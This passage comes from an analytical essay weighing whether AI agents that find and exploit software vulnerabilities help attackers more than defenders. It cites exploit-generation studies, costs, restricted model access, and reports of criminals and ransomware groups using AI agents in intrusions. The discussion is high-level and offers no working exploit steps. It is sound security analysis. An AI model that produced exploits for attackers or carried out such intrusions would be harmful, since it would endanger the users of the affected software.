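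One of the hosts added that the supply of zero-days was never the constraint, since the people who wanted them could already get them. But he thought lower prices could bring in new buyers, such as the gangs that now run tech-support scams. Ptacek replied to Zalewski that a new type of attack can matter a great deal for a while. When people first learned about SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, many sites became trivial to break into within months.

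The symmetry Zalewski described between attackers and defenders also doesn't hold once a bug has been found. In the interview, he pointed out that people searching for bugs are happy if half of their findings are correct, but nobody would accept a patch that works 90 percent of the time on a production system. Attackers also don't have to worry about an agent deleting the victim's database.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), security researcher and writer Bruce Schneier argues that whether AI favors attackers or defenders depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws it finds. He expects AI to favor defenders of new software, because they can find and remove vulnerabilities while writing it. Older software is harder to defend, because many internet-connected devices and industrial systems have no security team, and some cannot be updated at all. If defenders can find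 flaws in these systems but not fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate there. The best remaining defense may be a filter that blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.

The four disagree less about browsers and phones than about other products. Zalewski thinks neglected devices were already full of exploitable bugs, so a few more will change little. Ptacek thinks many were safe only because nobody skilled was looking. The 2025 figures partly support both. Attackers were already using simple flaws in business equipment, as Zalewski would expect. But they were also exploiting zero-days there, and 20 of the affected vendors had only one zero-day each, so attacks have plenty of room to spread.

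### Skill

A fuzzer is of little use to someone who cannot program, because the user has to write a harness, compile the target, and work out what a crash means. Agents can do much of this. Otto (2026), a cybersecurity reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found a vulnerability in six hours with two free models. One of the models suggested looking at WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites), particularly those that manage files.

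Otto chose WPIDE, a plugin with more than 40,000 installations that lets administrators edit and run code on their sites. It had a flaw that could let an attacker make unwanted changes through a logged-in administrator's browser (CVE-2026-124251). A security company confirmed the flaw within a day. Otto followed the instructions without knowing many of the terms in them. His success is little evidence about harder targets such as Linux, which he deliberately avoided, but doing the same with AFL would have been very difficult.

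Engineers at Anthropic with no security training had similar results with Mythos Preview. They asked it in the evening for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit the next morning, according to Carlini and colleagues.

Experts save time as well. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers at Trail of Bits had a model build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. The engineers estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. So agents also make fuzzing easier for both defenders and attackers.

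### Exploits and their cost

A fuzzer finds crashes but doesn't turn them into exploits. Experts took weeks to do that, and the delay protected users even when the crash was public. Agents have removed much of that delay. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

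OpenAI went further in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), its agents searched the Linux kernel, tried to reproduce each suspected bug, tested whether it was exploitable and wrote a patch. Security researchers reviewed the results before reporting them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 2,308 |
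| Reproduced by running them | 1,724 |
| Exploits that leak information | 291 |
| Exploits that give an ordinary user full control | 948 |

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploits. An attacker would first need a way onto the machine, because these exploits only raise the privileges of someone who already has an account or can run a program there.

Syzbot had been fuzzing the Linux kernel continuously for about nine years by then. If the kernel still held this many exploitable bugs, fuzzing had reached a floor because of the limits of fuzzers and of the people fixing their reports, not because few bugs were left. That favors Ptacek's view. It also means that defenders are far from the bottom of the Garfinkel and Dafoe table, where they would find nearly every bug that attackers find.

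Exploits are of some use to defenders because they show which bugs are dangerous, a question Gaynor and Friesenhahn argued about in 2019. A maintainer with hundreds of reports could fix those bugs first. But maintainers can fix a bug without an exploit if they can reproduce the crash. Attackers need the exploit, so making exploits easier to produce helps attackers more than defenders.

Protections against exploitation may also weaken. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that many of them worked by making attacks tedious, and that an agent can keep improving its exploit until it works. But a friend of Ptacek's at a large software company expected layered protections such as sandboxes to keep bugs difficult to exploit even after agents had made them easy to find.

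The price of a search affects attackers and defenders differently. A company that spends $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel then has to get about a thousand fixes to users, while a criminal group that needs one exploit can stop after finding the first. Schneier adds that attackers can spread the cost of a search over every victim that runs the same software, while defenders can do this only if they share what they find. Linux is a favorable case because one company's search can protect everyone who uses it, but there may be nobody willing to pay for a similar search of a hospital's billing program.

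### Restricted access

Fuzzing offers no precedent for giving defenders a tool first, because AFL was free to everyone from the start. A company can restrict a language model to defenders, at least for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it initially gave to roughly 50 organizations.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie called the decision responsible but objected that one company was choosing whose software got protection first. It chose large vendors, which make the kind of software that models know best, and left out medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could use a similar model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not know how to look for.

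The head start may also be short. According to Schneier, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, though reproducing a known result is easier than finding it. Ptacek expected Chinese models that anyone can download to catch up within about nine months. A few months would be enough for a browser maker to fix many bugs and deliver the updates, but not for open-source projects that have fixed only about 12 percent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported. Extra time doesn't help a device that can't be updated.

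Criminals already use AI models. In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found the flaw first and told the vendor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that mistakes in the exploit had probably limited it too. In October, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that ransomware gangs had used AI agents to target an estimated 62 organizations, with a person approving the agents' actions.

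The overall figures for 2026 suggest that attackers are exploiting known flaws faster. Vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and by then attackers had exploited 141 of the year's vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The count of exploited vulnerabilities includes flaws that attackers first used after a patch was out, so it is not comparable with the 90 zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to quick use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, 2026). One of Google's analysts thought attackers might find it easier to have AI examine patches than to search for new bugs.

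So far, attackers seem to gain more from the patch gap than from discovery. Disclosures roughly doubled, while the monthly number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two-thirds. That is consistent with defenders finding many bugs that attackers never use, although it still means more attacks. The figures end in August, before the wave of incidents that some experts called "Black October." *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes that wave to AI that found vulnerabilities and helped hackers exploit them. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) includes a decade-old flaw in PHP among the examples and concludes that AI has given attackers an edge. One bad month is too little to settle the question, especially when some of the alarming news was defenders announcing flaws they had found.

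### Beyond memory errors

The fuzzing precedent mostly concerns memory-safety bugs, which made up about a third of the zero-days attackers exploited in 2025. Many of the others were command injection flaws, missing permission checks or design flaws. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would have missed most of these, whether an attacker or a defender ran it.

Agents can find flaws that involve no memory error. According to Ptacek, Carlini's agent loop found a serious SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system. Otto's WordPress flaw was also of this kind, as was the criminals' zero-day in May, which bypassed the second step of a two-step login.

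Attackers can check such findings more easily than defenders can. An attacker who bypasses a login can see that it worked. A defender who wants to know whether a program has any such flaw needs a complete description of who may do what, and few programs have one. Memory-safe languages don't help much, because a program written entirely in Rust can still let the wrong person log in.
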